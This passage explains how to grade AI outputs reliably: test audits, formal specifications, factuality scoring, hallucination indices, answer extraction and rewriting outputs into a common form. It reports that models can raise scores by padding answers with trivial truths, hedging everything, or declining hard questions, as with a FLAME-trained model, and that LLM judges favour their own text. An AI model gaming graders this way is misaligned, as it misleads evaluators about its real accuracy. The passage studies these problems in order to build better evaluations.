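One objection is that maintainers' judgments are partly a matter of taste. They rejected 32% of patches that their own projects had once merged, and some of those rejections must reflect changing standards or personal preference. METR raises the possibility that documentation and formatting will matter less if AI agents do the maintenance, but considers this somewhat unlikely because such standards seem useful to anyone working on a large project. The duplicated function would cause trouble for an AI maintainer too.

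When people disagree about a criterion, an experiment could help. Several developers or agents would make the same further change to two versions of a program that behave identically, one that meets the criterion and one that doesn't. The experimenter would then compare how long the changes take and how often they break something. If there is no difference, the criterion is probably a matter of taste. This takes much more work than asking a reviewer, but it only has to be done once for each disputed criterion.

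### Proving that a program is correct

A proof can cover every input, which tests can't. It needs a formal specification, a precise statement of how the program's output must relate to its input. For a program f, this usually has the form

for every x, if Pre(x) then Post(x, f(x)),

where Pre says which inputs the program has to handle and Post says what must be true of the result. For a program that sorts a list of numbers, Post says that the output is in ascending order and contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. A proof assistant can then check a proof of this statement just as it checks a proof in mathematics.

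The checker only has to verify a proof that somebody else has found. It can do this even though, because of the halting problem, no program can decide for every f whether the statement is true. A submission without a valid proof may still be correct.

Specifications, like tests, can be too weak or too strict. If a specification for sorting omits the requirement that the output contain the same numbers as the input, a program that always returns an empty list is provably correct, because an empty list is in order. A specification that limits memory use when the user doesn't care about it will exclude good programs.

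Formal specifications work best when someone can state the whole requirement briefly. For example, decompressing a compressed file should return the original. When a developer rewrites a slow program to make it faster, the old version can serve as the specification, and the proof has to show that new(x) = old(x) for every x. Most bug reports are much less complete, and nobody knows how to formalise "easy to navigate". A proof also doesn't cover speed or readability unless the specification includes them, and its guarantee depends on the compiler and hardware working as expected.

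AI systems can now write very long formal proofs, so the specification may become harder to supply than the proof. A specification is useful even without a proof, since a grader can run the program on thousands of random inputs and check whether Post holds each time.

### LLM judges of code quality

Judging the quality of code still requires reading it, and at scale the reader is usually an LLM. Evidence on how style affects these judges is mixed. Jadhav and colleagues found almost no penalty for casual wording in programming answers, but Moon and colleagues found that comments and variable names affect judges of code.

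*The effort halo* audits a judge that Faros AI uses to compare coding models. The judge marks each patch against a checklist without running it. Among patches that failed every test, those from a model that solved only 16% of the tasks overall averaged 0.86 out of 1, higher than those from a model that solved 33%.

The company tried to find the cause by editing failed patches. Adding or removing comments had almost no effect, and adding logging and error handling lowered the scores by about 0.05. It concluded by elimination that the judge was responding to the overall structure of the code. As evidence, it noted that failed patches from Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.68 when the model worked through a system called Agentless and 0.47 when it worked through one called SWE-agent.

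That comparison is weaker than it looks, because switching systems can also change how close a failed patch is to working. Some of the patches counted as failures may have been correct, since many came from SWE-Bench Pro, where a single name missing from the task description can make every test fail. On SWE-bench Verified, Faros AI checked for mechanical faults such as broken imports and found them in only about 1% of the high-scoring failures. It now treats differences below 0.07 as ties and uses tasks with working tests to correct close comparisons.

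This problem is less likely to affect an LLM that audits the tests. Aggarwal and Hu's judges never saw the submissions, so no model's coding style could have influenced them. The validation agent in Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) writes tests that adapt to each submission, which helps when the task leaves names unstated. But how the code looks might influence the agent, so its developers should check for that with paired rewrites.

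### Which checks to run first

The tests should be checked before they are used to grade anything. After that, it makes sense to start with the checks that depend least on presentation.

1. **Check the tests.** The reference solution should pass and the unmodified code should fail. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) adds that a grader should accept permitted alternative spellings of an output and give the same verdict twice. It also helps to try several correct solutions by different people, and some with deliberate bugs. If the tests need a particular name, put it in the task. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that benchmarks should publish their audit results and any hidden requirements.
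2. **Run the hidden tests.** Do this in isolation from the rest of the machine, and include the project's existing tests. Tests that the model wrote for its own patch are weak evidence. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) found that the share of new test files with strong checks ranged from 18% to 67%, depending on the agent.
3. **Confirm that the requested part does the work.** If the user asked for a library, disable it and see whether the tests fail.
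4. **Look beyond the chosen tests.** Try random inputs against a specification, or require a proof if a failure would be very costly.
5. **Apply the project's automatic checks.** Programs can check types and many naming rules. A formatter can correct the layout, so there is no need to take off marks for it.
6. **Read what is left.** Maintainers, or an LLM judge that has been compared with them, can assess design and readability. Keep this score separate from the test results.

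If many submissions fail the same test for the same reason, someone should read that test before blaming the models.

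## Grading factual claims one at a time

When an LLM judge scores a whole article for accuracy, a confident tone can raise the score. Splitting the article into single claims and checking each one against outside evidence can limit this effect. The claim that a bridge opened in 1932 is equally true in an elegant essay and a clumsy one. But the grader still has to read the text to find the claims, so presentation affects this method more than it affects grading code by running it.

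### From a text to a score

1. Split the text into claims that each contain one piece of information.
2. Reword each claim so that it makes sense on its own. Nobody can look up "She won it twice" without knowing who won what.
3. Search for evidence, for example in Wikipedia, on the web or in documents the user trusts.
4. Mark the claim as supported if the evidence backs it up, and as not supported otherwise.
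5. Combine the marks into a score.

Grading whole sentences would be too coarse, though simpler. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

A language model usually does the splitting and rewording, and seems to do both well on plain factual material. Two researchers checked 410 claims by hand for *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026). One claim misrepresented the answer it came from, and 13 made no sense without their context.

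Searching for evidence makes a large difference. When Min and colleagues had ChatGPT grade claims from memory in biographies written by another model, it accepted 82.1% of them, while human checkers had accepted 42.5%. When ChatGPT could consult Wikipedia passages, it accepted 47.6%.

If a text contains T claims and the evidence supports S of them, its factual precision is

P = S / T.

A model can get perfect precision by writing one safe sentence. To count coverage as well, developers choose a number K of supported claims that a full answer should contain, and calculate

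R_K = min(1, S / K)

F1@K = 2 × P × R_K / (P + R_K).

F1@K is low if either precision or coverage is low. *HalluLens* (2025) cites a comparison in which Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but scored 73.5 on F1@64, while GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0. The score also depends on K. GPT-4 Turbo's fell to 66.4 when K was 178.

### FActScore, SAFE and their successors

Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, which is the average factual precision of a model's answers, excluding prompts it declines to answer. They had people check biographies by three AI systems against Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. PerplexityAI's citations did not indicate accuracy, since 36.0% of its supported sentences had one and so did 37.6% of its unsupported sentences. A grader that trusted sentences with citations would therefore have been responding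 to presentation rather than accuracy.

Human checking cost $4 per biography, so FActScore introduced an automatic version and reported an error below 2%. That error is the gap between the automatic and human scores for a whole system. It can be low even when many individual claims are misjudged, because wrongly accepted claims can cancel out wrongly rejected ones. Marking claims at random would have missed one system's score by only 7.5 points. The best checker also varied by system, and the one that came within 0.4 points for ChatGPT was off by 9.9 for PerplexityAI.

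SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, extended the method beyond biographies by using Google Search as its source. It rewords vague claims and drops irrelevant ones before checking the rest. VeriScore, from the same year, extracts only verifiable claims and reads the neighbouring sentences as it does so, so it needs no separate rewording step. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes a later method, FaStFact, that reduces the number of searches by first judging some claims by the model's own confidence. ChatGPT's results from memory are a reason to test that shortcut carefully, although current models have far more factual knowledge.

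The best recent evidence on agreement with people comes from Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* Two of them independently labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's marks. VeriScore matched their consensus on 84% of the claims, while the two people agreed with each other on 78%. Where both people agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. It therefore probably underestimates precision, and a rejected claim is worth checking again before calling it false.

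A score that agrees with human judgments may still depend on presentation. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) suggests an easy test, which is to add a sentence such as "The summary entails information in the document" to the summary and see whether the score rises.

### Seven true claims and a false impression

Suppose a model writes this about an imaginary dairy:

"The Marlow dairy opened in 1962 and employs 240 people. Last year it installed a £2 million bottling line. Three customers fell ill after drinking its milk. The dairy recalled 9,000 bottles, and its director, Ann Reed, resigned."

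| Claim | Mark |
|---|---|
| The Marlow dairy opened in 1962 | Supported |
| The Marlow dairy employs 240 people | Not supported: it employs 210 |
| The Marlow dairy installed a new bottling line last year | Supported |
| The new bottling line cost £2 million | Supported |
| Three customers fell ill after drinking the Marlow dairy's milk | Supported |
| The Marlow dairy recalled 9,000 bottles | Supported |
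| Ann Reed was the director of the Marlow dairy | Supported |
| Ann Reed resigned as director | Supported |

The precision is 7/8 = 0.875. With K = 10, coverage is 0.7 and F1@K is about 0.78. With K = 20, F1@K is 0.50.

The old bottling line made people ill, but most readers would conclude that the new one did. The dairy installed the new line only after the recall and Reed's resignation. The grader caught a harmless mistake about staff numbers but missed this damaging one, because none of the eight claims is about cause and effect.

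Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) tested this weakness in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*. They split 1,303 accurate summaries of books and television episodes into events and shuffled the events within each summary. A language model then wrote each set of events as a smooth story in the new order. People checked a sample of the stories and found that nearly all kept the original events but had a different meaning.

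A grader should give the accurate summary a higher score than the shuffled story. FActScore did so 50.45% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The best existing method, having GPT-4o mini read the whole text, did so 64.23% of the time. The open models tested had at most 70 billion parameters, so current models may do much better.

The same experiment included accurate summaries retold in another form, such as a flashback. Their scores hardly changed, which is what a designer wants. But FActScore's insensitivity to order is also why it failed to detect the shuffled stories.

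Zheng and colleagues propose a repair called DoveScore, which separates events from descriptions and checks whether the events are in the right order:

DoveScore = α × (share of events supported) × (order score) + (1 − α) × (share of descriptions supported).

Here α is the proportion of claims that are events. The order score is 1 minus the fraction of pairs of events that are in the wrong order. The dairy paragraph has five events and three descriptions. The new bottling line comes before the illness, the recall and the resignation when it should come after them, so three of the ten pairs are wrong. That gives

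(5/8) × 1 × 0.7 + (3/8) × (2/3) ≈ 0.69,

down from 0.875. The program has to work out when the text implies that things happened, since scoring the order of mention would penalise an honest flashback.

DoveScore got 65.25% on the shuffled stories, barely better than GPT-4o mini did by reading the whole text. It also can't detect a false cause when the events are in the right order. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) gives an example about a couple's fight and break-up. If John had already decided to leave Marilyn before the fight, the sentence is consistent with the facts but misleading, because it suggests that the fight caused the break-up. A grader could catch some of these cases by also listing and checking the conclusions a reader would draw. But it would have to interpret the prose to find them, which splitting the text into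 claims was supposed to avoid.

### Lost hedges and missing facts

The sentence "One small trial suggests that the drug may help patients over 65" limits its claim in at least three ways. If the splitter reduces it to "The drug helps patients", a careful writer loses a mark for a claim they didn't make. *TriQua* (2026) addresses this by checking a fact and its qualifiers as one item.

Keeping the hedge creates a smaller problem, because a grader can almost always find evidence that something "may help", so a model can improve its precision by hedging everything. Asking the model to state a probability reduces the benefit of doing this.

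Omissions are harder to catch because there is no claim to check. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that says she was queen and had been excluded from the succession, but doesn't explain how she regained her place in it. The biography's precision is high even though it leaves out something a reader would want to know.

F1@K doesn't solve this, because it counts supported claims regardless of which ones they are. Twenty facts about Mary's childhood would get full coverage at K = 20. A developer who knows which facts a good answer must contain can list them and check for each one. Equal weights cause a similar problem for errors, since a wrong staff number lowers the score as much as a wrong dose of medicine.

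### Padding with easy truths

*Core* (2024) points out that a biography of Joe Biden could repeat "Biden is a human" ten times and get perfect precision. A model can also add vague statements that are almost certain to be true. If the dairy paragraph gained eight of these, such as "The Marlow dairy is a business", its precision would rise from 0.875 to 15/16, or about 0.94. Its F1@K at K = 20 would rise from 0.50 to 0.83, so padding raises the score even more when coverage is counted.

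The fix in *Core* is to count only claims that are informative and unique. This also helps when the splitter produces poor claims. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) gives the example "2025 is a date". A checker would mark this as supported, and the writer would get credit for an uninformative claim.

Padding matters most when the score trains a model. One of the five training methods that Amatya and colleagues examined, FactGRPO, has a reward that includes

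S / (1 + T).

At the same precision, this term rises with the number of claims. An answer with 8 supported claims out of 10 gets 0.73, and one with 32 out of 40 gets 0.78. The reward also has a relevance term, but that term had little influence, and answers with more true but irrelevant claims got higher rewards.

It is less clear that the model learned to exploit this. When Amatya and colleagues excluded irrelevant claims, the FactGRPO model's precision on biographies fell by 4.1 points, while the untrained model's fell by 6.8. On more general questions, the trained model's precision fell slightly more, by 15.3 points compared with 12.7. They trained a small model for a tenth of the published number of steps, so a longer run might show a larger drop. Where the two human labellers agreed, the filter for irrelevant claims was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed,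 so the true losses are probably smaller.

Rewarding precision alone instead makes answers too short. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a reward based on VeriScore that needs extra terms for detail and relevance to prevent this. FAITH, another method in the comparison by Amatya and colleagues, had the highest precision on biographies because its answers were about one sentence long and contained 0.4 supported claims on average, but it had the lowest F1@K. Developers should therefore report the number of claims alongside the precision.

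### Short questions and the option not to answer

A question such as "In what year did the bridge open?" needs no splitting, because the answer is already a single claim. The main difficulty is how to score a model that declines to answer. Counting declined questions as errors encourages guessing, since a guess might be right. Leaving them out lets a model improve its score by answering only easy questions. Amatya and colleagues observed this in a model trained with a method called FLAME. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted was 21.5%, compared with 18.1% for the untrained model, but it declined more questions and its overall accuracy was no better.

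Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), at the testing company Artificial Analysis, built *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark that separates these outcomes. They tell models to answer only if they are confident. A grading model then compares each reply with a reference answer and marks it correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the reference answer is 24.8, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply counts as not attempted only if it gives no answer, so a wrong answer is marked incorrect even if the model sounds unsure.

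Let c, p, i and a be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers. Then

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a).

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. This differs from the share of all its answers that are wrong, which also depends on how much the model knows. The table gives results for three models from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). The shares of wrong answers and the accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 follow from its other figures and the formulas.

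| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | about 4.5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | about 2% | 4% | 46 |

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest accuracy but also gave nearly four times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon, which the index ranks first. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy, so extensive knowledge doesn't stop a model from guessing.

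The index gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for an incorrect one and 0 for declining. If a model thinks its answer has a probability q of being right, answering is worth q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average, which is positive only when q is above one half. With a penalty of w for a wrong answer, the model should answer when

q > w / (1 + w).

If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 3, the model should answer only when it is at least 75% sure. A penalty of 9 raises this to 90%. The right penalty depends on the use, because a wrong guess does little harm in a pub quiz but a wrong drug dose could kill someone.

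A single index can still reward a model for declining to answer. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that declined every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company's overall ranking now counts accuracy and the hallucination rate separately, with twice as much weight on accuracy. A model that declined every question would still earn full marks for its hallucination rate. Publishing the shares of correct, incorrect and unattempted answers avoids the problem, because users can apply their own penalty.

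### Claims that nobody can settle

FActScore assumes that its source settles every claim beyond dispute and never contradicts itself. Wikipedia comes fairly close for biographies. But when Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims, only 13 conflicted with an individual sentence in Wikipedia. Another seven were unsupported because Wikipedia didn't mention something it probably would have if it were true, such as an actress's role in a famous film. Five were subjective, and in one case Wikipedia gave inconsistent counts of the awards a film had brought its director.

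For less famous subjects, a claim's absence from the source is much weaker evidence against it. Amatya and colleagues checked claims from biographies against web searches and then against the subject's Wikipedia article. Switching to the article lowered precision by about 20 points and changed the ranking of the training methods. The article supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web search had supported. *FactAlign* (2024) found that replacing Google with Wikipedia in SAFE had less effect, with a correlation of 0.93 between the numbers of supported claims. But SAFE could search all of Wikipedia in that test, and scores can correlate closely even if one source consistently supports fewer claims.

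A third mark helps when the evidence doesn't settle a claim. *Veri-R1* (2025) trains a checker to choose between "support", "refute" and "not enough information". If the evidence supports 12 claims out of 20, refutes two and leaves six unsettled, a report can give all three counts. Precision would be 0.60 if the six unsettled claims counted as false and 0.86 if they were excluded, and neither figure alone describes the text well.

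If unsettled claims count as false in training, the model will learn to avoid true but obscure facts. If they don't count, it can invent details that nobody can look up, such as what two ministers said in private. A small penalty is a reasonable compromise, and an expert should check a sample of the unsettled claims to see how many are true.

When good sources conflict, more searching may not help. Two census offices may count a city's population differently, and historians may disagree about why a war began. The developer can decide in advance which source takes priority, as long as they name it when reporting the score. For a real dispute, the grader can instead check whether the text says the sources disagree and reports each of them correctly. Predictions can't be graded until the outcome is known, and matters of taste don't belong in a factual score.

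## Putting outputs into a common form before grading

Splitting an essay into single claims before grading removes much of its presentation. Canonicalization applies this idea more widely by converting every output into a common form. A short program can convert numerical answers, but essays usually require a language model, which may change the content along with the style.

### Why a common form works with any grader

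If a function c gives every restyled version of an output x the same form c(x), then any grader that reads only c(x) is style-invariant. This holds even for a grader with a strong bias towards bullet points, because c(x) is the same whether or not x had them.

Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024), in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, define the idea precisely for geometric data, such as a set of points that should count as the same after a rotation. They require that every version of an input maps to the same form, and that this form is one of those versions. For text, the first requirement provides invariance and the second protects the substance, since without it c could turn every essay into a blank page.

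The alternative is to score many versions of an output and take the average. An average over every version is exactly invariant, because the set of versions is the same whichever one you start from. But that set can be too large to score. Ten points have 3,628,800 possible orders, and nobody can list every paraphrase of an essay, so a developer has to use a sample. Suppose the scores of an essay's paraphrases have a standard deviation of 0.6. The mean of nine independent paraphrases then has a standard error of 0.6/√9 = 0.2, but it requires nine scores instead of one. Averaging also can't remove a bias that affects all the paraphrases equally. If all nine versions of a boastful essay are still boastful, the mean includes the full bonus for boasting.

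Averaging over all rotations does have one advantage over a canonical form, because it avoids sudden jumps. Dym and colleagues prove that, for rotations of a large enough set of points, a tiny change in the input must sometimes produce a very different canonical form. Their theorem doesn't cover text, but similar jumps happen there. For example, a program that takes the last number in a reply will read "The total is 18" as 18, and "The total is 18, which I checked in 2 ways" as 2.

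### Extracting short answers

To grade a short answer, a program finds the final answer in the reply, converts it to a standard notation and compares it with the key. "0.5" and "1/2" should become the same number. Mistakes in these steps have greatly changed benchmark results.

Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) explains why the company's leaderboard marked many correct mathematics answers wrong. Models were supposed to end each answer with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." Some correct answers used another sentence, and in other cases the grading program couldn't read an interval or tell that two sets were equal. Hugging Face replaced the program and graded all 3,751 models again, which raised the average score by 4.66 points. The scores of DeepSeek's models almost tripled because those models usually put the answer in a typeset box that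 the old program couldn't read.

This benchmark was supposed to measure mathematics, so ignoring the required format should not count as failing part of the task, as it would in a benchmark of how well models follow instructions.

Even reasonable extraction rules can disagree. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, saved one model's replies to 1,319 school mathematics problems and applied three rules to the same text:

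| Rule | Accuracy | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take the last number in the reply | 90.37% | Can pick up a number that comes after the answer |
| Take the number after a special marker | 87.87% | Missed answers that weren't next to the marker |
| Look for phrases such as "answer is", or a closing equals sign | 54.59% | Sometimes took a number from the working |

The extraction rule that produces the highest score isn't necessarily the best, since a rule can also pick out the right number by luck. Verma recommends testing the extractor on hand-labelled replies and reporting its exact rules with the score.

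Number formats cause subtler errors. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) examined a benchmark that poses the same mathematics problems in 11 languages. A widely used grading program deleted commas and treated a full stop as a decimal point, so it read "2.000", which can mean two thousand in French, as 2. It also couldn't handle the Bengali numerals that some models used. Fixing how the program extracted answers was alone enough to raise GPT-5's French score from 80.0% to 90.0%, and the Bengali score of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, from 45.2% to 86.4%. Also correcting mistakes in the questions brought GPT-5's French score to 98.4%. Researchers using the original scores could have concluded that GPT-5 was much worse at mathematics in French.

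These errors don't affect all models equally, so they can change rankings as well as scores. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a pattern-matching program failed to find an answer in 94.1% of one small EuroLLM model's replies to a general-knowledge test, but in only 1.2% of the replies from a larger model in the same family.

A few precautions catch most of these problems. MathArena, a platform for testing models on mathematics, asks a model to restate its answer if the program can't read it. As *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) explains, MathArena also had an LLM judge grade the answers, and people reviewed the fewer than 1% of cases where the judge and the program disagreed. Since August 2026, it has used an LLM-based program to extract the answers. That should handle more formats, but it needs its own tests, because a language model may correct a wrong answer while copying it.

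The answer key has to go through the same process. *ASyMOB* (2025) found a benchmark question whose correct answer was ½√x, but the key had a stray comma between ½ and √x, so a program would reject every correct reply.

Developers also have to decide what to do with replies their extractor can't read. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports that its extractor succeeded on 98.7% of 500 hand-checked replies, and it leaves the failures out of the accuracy score. Almost half of those failures were replies with several contradictory answers. Leaving failures out helps a model that hedges between two answers, so it would be safer to count them as wrong and report how many there were.

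No set of rules suits every question. Hugging Face's new program accepts 0.333333 for 1/3, which is fine unless the question asks for an exact value. The rules in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) reduce "A common color is blue." to "blue". They also discard single letters as junk, so on a multiple-choice test they would discard every reply of "A".

### Asking authors to fill in a template

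Longer work has no standard notation, but a developer can ask every author to use the same headings. This removes differences in layout and order, and it reminds authors to include things they might forget. It also risks less distortion than having someone else rewrite the work, because authors know what they meant.

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) used a template to compare research proposals by 49 experts with proposals by an AI system. Each proposal had a title, a problem statement, a motivation, a method, an experiment plan, example test cases and a fallback plan.

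Si and colleagues expected differences in tone to remain because people may write more informally, so they also had a language model rewrite all the proposals in one style. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the AI proposals from the human ones were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The first author also read every rewritten human proposal to check that nothing was missing. Reviewers then rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones, and these precautions make it less likely that style was the reason.

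Template designers have to decide how to handle empty fields. *SGHA* (2026), which compares systems that propose research problems, marks them "not provided". This is honest, but the pattern of empty fields may reveal which system wrote the proposal, and a judge may prefer fuller forms. Having a model fill the gaps would be worse, because the judge would then be grading ideas that the original system didn't propose.

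A template can also affect the work itself. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* finds that models give less varied answers when they must use a structured format. If variety matters, it is better to let the model answer freely and convert the answer afterwards.

With any template, it helps to test whether graders can still guess the source. *IdeaTaste* (2026) put AI proposals and real papers into the same five-field template and asked reviewers which kind they were reading. The sample was half AI and half human, so reviewers couldn't do well by always giving the same answer.

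### Rewriting prose in one plain style

If the work already exists, someone else has to convert it. Removing the formatting is the easiest part and can make a large difference. Soumik gave five LLM judges pairs of answers with the same content, one with headings and bullet points and the other in plain prose. Four judges strongly preferred the formatted version. On a sample of 30 pairs, these four chose it 73% to 97% of the time, while two human readers averaged 57%. A program can remove headings and bold type without changing the words, but it should keep tables and code indentation, since those carry information.

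Changing the wording takes a language model. The clearest measurement of how rewording affects scores comes from a 2025 creativity experiment by Urban, Kmoníčková and Urban, *AI is Misled by GenAI*. They gave seven language models and 30 people a version of the Alternative Uses Task, which asks for unusual uses for everyday objects, and four automated tools scored the answers for originality. The AI answers scored higher than the human ones, with a median advantage of d = 1.46, where d is the difference between two averages in standard deviations. When the researchers reworded the AI answers to be less wordy while keeping the core ideas, the advantage fell to d = 0.80.

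The rewording therefore removed about 45% of the advantage, but this isn't quite the share due to style. Style accounted for less if shortening the answers removed details that made the ideas original, and for more if some AI style survived the rewording. The human answers kept their original wording, and rewording them too would have been a fairer test.

Before the rewording, the AI answers were also less varied than the human ones, with a median difference of d = 0.85. The difference fell to 0.57 afterward, so some of the apparent similarity among AI ideas came from how they were worded.

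Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, had GPT-4.1 rewrite both the 341 ideas from human teams and the 4,541 from teams of AI agents as plain descriptions of about 100 words each, without jargon or brand names. Five people then rated the ideas without knowing where they came from. The AI teams' ideas still scored higher (d = 1.50), almost entirely because they seemed more novel. This is good evidence that their advantage wasn't just due to wording.

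GPT-4.1 had also produced many of the AI ideas, so it may have rewritten AI text more faithfully than human text. The fixed length could also have hurt one side, since a rewriter has to invent something to stretch a 40-word idea to 100 words and cut something from a 300-word one. Using a model that had produced none of the ideas, and setting a maximum length instead of a fixed one, would have reduced these risks.

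A common style won't help a judge that can't follow the argument. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) rewrote 72 student solutions in a standard format after an LLM judge had misgraded each by at least two points. The judge still misgraded 88.9% of them by at least two points, so untidy writing was evidently not the main problem.

### A judge's preference for its own text

LLM judges tend to favour answers they wrote themselves. If they recognise those answers by their style, restyling the answers should reduce the bias. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), restyling lowered a measure of this bias from 18.7% to 7.2% for one small Llama model and from 8.4% to 5.9% for a small Qwen model, but didn't eliminate it.

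Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, looked for the reason. They had models answer multiple-choice questions about long passages and give their reasoning. Each judge then chose between its own answer and another model's, in cases where only one was correct. The important cases are those where the judge's own answer was wrong.

Replacing two words in a judge's own answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to recognise the answer and less likely to choose it wrongly. For Mistral Small, the share of correct decisions in these cases rose from 26.8% to 33.5%. Human raters saw no difference in quality between the original and altered answers, so worse writing probably doesn't explain the change.

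Mahbub and Feng then moved closer to a common form by having the judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers would be in the judge's style. They expected the bias to shrink further, but it grew. They attribute this to the judge favoring whichever answer it agreed with once the styles matched. Paraphrasing does not change which answer the judge agrees with, even when that answer is wrong.

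The judge may also have weakened the rival's argument while paraphrasing it. Mahbub and Feng's result shows that making two texts sound alike can make a judge less fair. It doesn't rule out the more usual arrangement, where an outside model rewrites both answers, because they didn't test it.

Code allows a cleaner experiment, because a program can confirm that the rewritten version behaves like the original. Mahbub and Feng had an outside model restyle the judge's code and discarded the 2% of rewrites whose output changed. When the judge's own solution was wrong and GPT-4o's was right, Llama 3.3 70B as judge chose the correct solution in 50% of cases after the restyling, up from 39%. Llama 3.1 70B did not improve.

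Anyone who adds a rewriting step can measure self-preference before and after it. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares the rank a judge gives its own answer with the ranks that other judges give the same answer, so a model doesn't look biased just because it writes well.

### How rewriting goes wrong

**Rewriting can repair errors.** In the RATE experiments, GPT-4o corrected a review's spelling without being asked. A model that tidies up a student's solution may likewise change "3 × 4 = 11" to "3 × 4 = 12". Translating a flawed proof into Lean carries the same risk.

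**Rewriting can drop qualifications.** *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a rewriting prompt to hide whether a person or an AI wrote a sentence in a peer review. The prompt bans hedges and recommendations and limits each sentence to 12–18 words. It turns "The authors should add ablations" into "Ablation experiments are absent from the paper." (An ablation removes part of a system to see whether that part matters.) This is reasonable for studying who noticed the problem, but the same rules would also delete the hedge from a cautious factual claim, as careless claim splitting does.

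**The rewriter adds content or style of its own.** The amount depends on the model. *PersonaFactory* (2026), which rewrites users' messages to chatbots, found that Ministral 3 14B added content to 8.9% of them under the simplest instructions, while Gemma 4 31B added none. Added style is harder to avoid. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), three models rewrote personal stories. With no instruction beyond rewriting, 13 markers of style shifted by an average of d = 1.16. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced this to 0.76.

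A style that the rewriter adds to every output is harmless by itself, since a common style is the aim. The rewriter causes problems when it changes some authors' work more than others'. For example, it may leave a text that already resembles its own style almost unchanged, but remove three details from a clumsy human text and add a tidy conclusion.

**Rewriting doesn't hide the author.** *IdeaLens* (2026) reduced 1,000 documents to outlines and paraphrased them. A commercial AI detector then labelled almost all the human documents as AI-written, so the paraphrase had removed the signs of human wording. But a detector trained on the ideas could still tell the human outlines from the AI ones. No rewriter can prevent this without changing the ideas, which a grader needs to see to judge them. If a judge is prejudiced against AI work, rewriting may only make the prejudice harder to notice.

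### Three tests for a rewriter

**Planted errors can show whether rewriting removes mistakes.** The test is to add one known mistake to each of a set of good answers, rewrite the answers, and count how many of the mistakes remain. The flawed and unsupported research ideas that Ji and colleagues wrote would also work for this test.

An invented example shows why the test matters. A judge gives 8 points to a correct answer in plain prose. It deducts 2 points for an error and adds 1 for polish, so a polished answer with an error gets 7 and loses to the correct one. The developer adds a rewriter that reduces the bonus for polish from 1 point to 0.2. When the developer plants errors in 100 polished answers, the rewriter silently corrects 30 of them.

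| Answer | Score before rewriting | Score after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Error, polished: the error survives (70 cases) | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| Error, polished: the rewriter corrects it (30 cases) | 7.0 | 8.2 |

The correct answer won all 100 comparisons before the rewriting but only 70 afterwards, even though the style bias fell by 80% and the correct answer's average lead grew from 1.0 to 1.2 points. A developer who measured only the bias and the average lead would think the rewriter was a success.

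Even if a rewriter leaves all 100 planted errors in place, its true rate of repairing errors could still be about 3%. The planted errors should resemble real ones, because a rewriter may correct plausible mistakes even if it leaves absurd ones alone.

**Rewrite the result again.** A common form counts as a version of the original, so rewriting it should produce the same form:

c(c(x)) = c(x).

A program that normalises numbers should pass this test exactly. A language model will rarely return identical text, but the claims should stay the same and the score should barely change. If every round removes another detail, the first round probably removed some too.

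*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) found that only 13.1% of the original events remained after a small Mistral model had rewritten texts three times to make them "sound more human". The prompt asked for more variety rather than a fixed form, and larger models would probably do better. Passing the test isn't enough, because a program that deletes everything after the first sentence passes perfectly.

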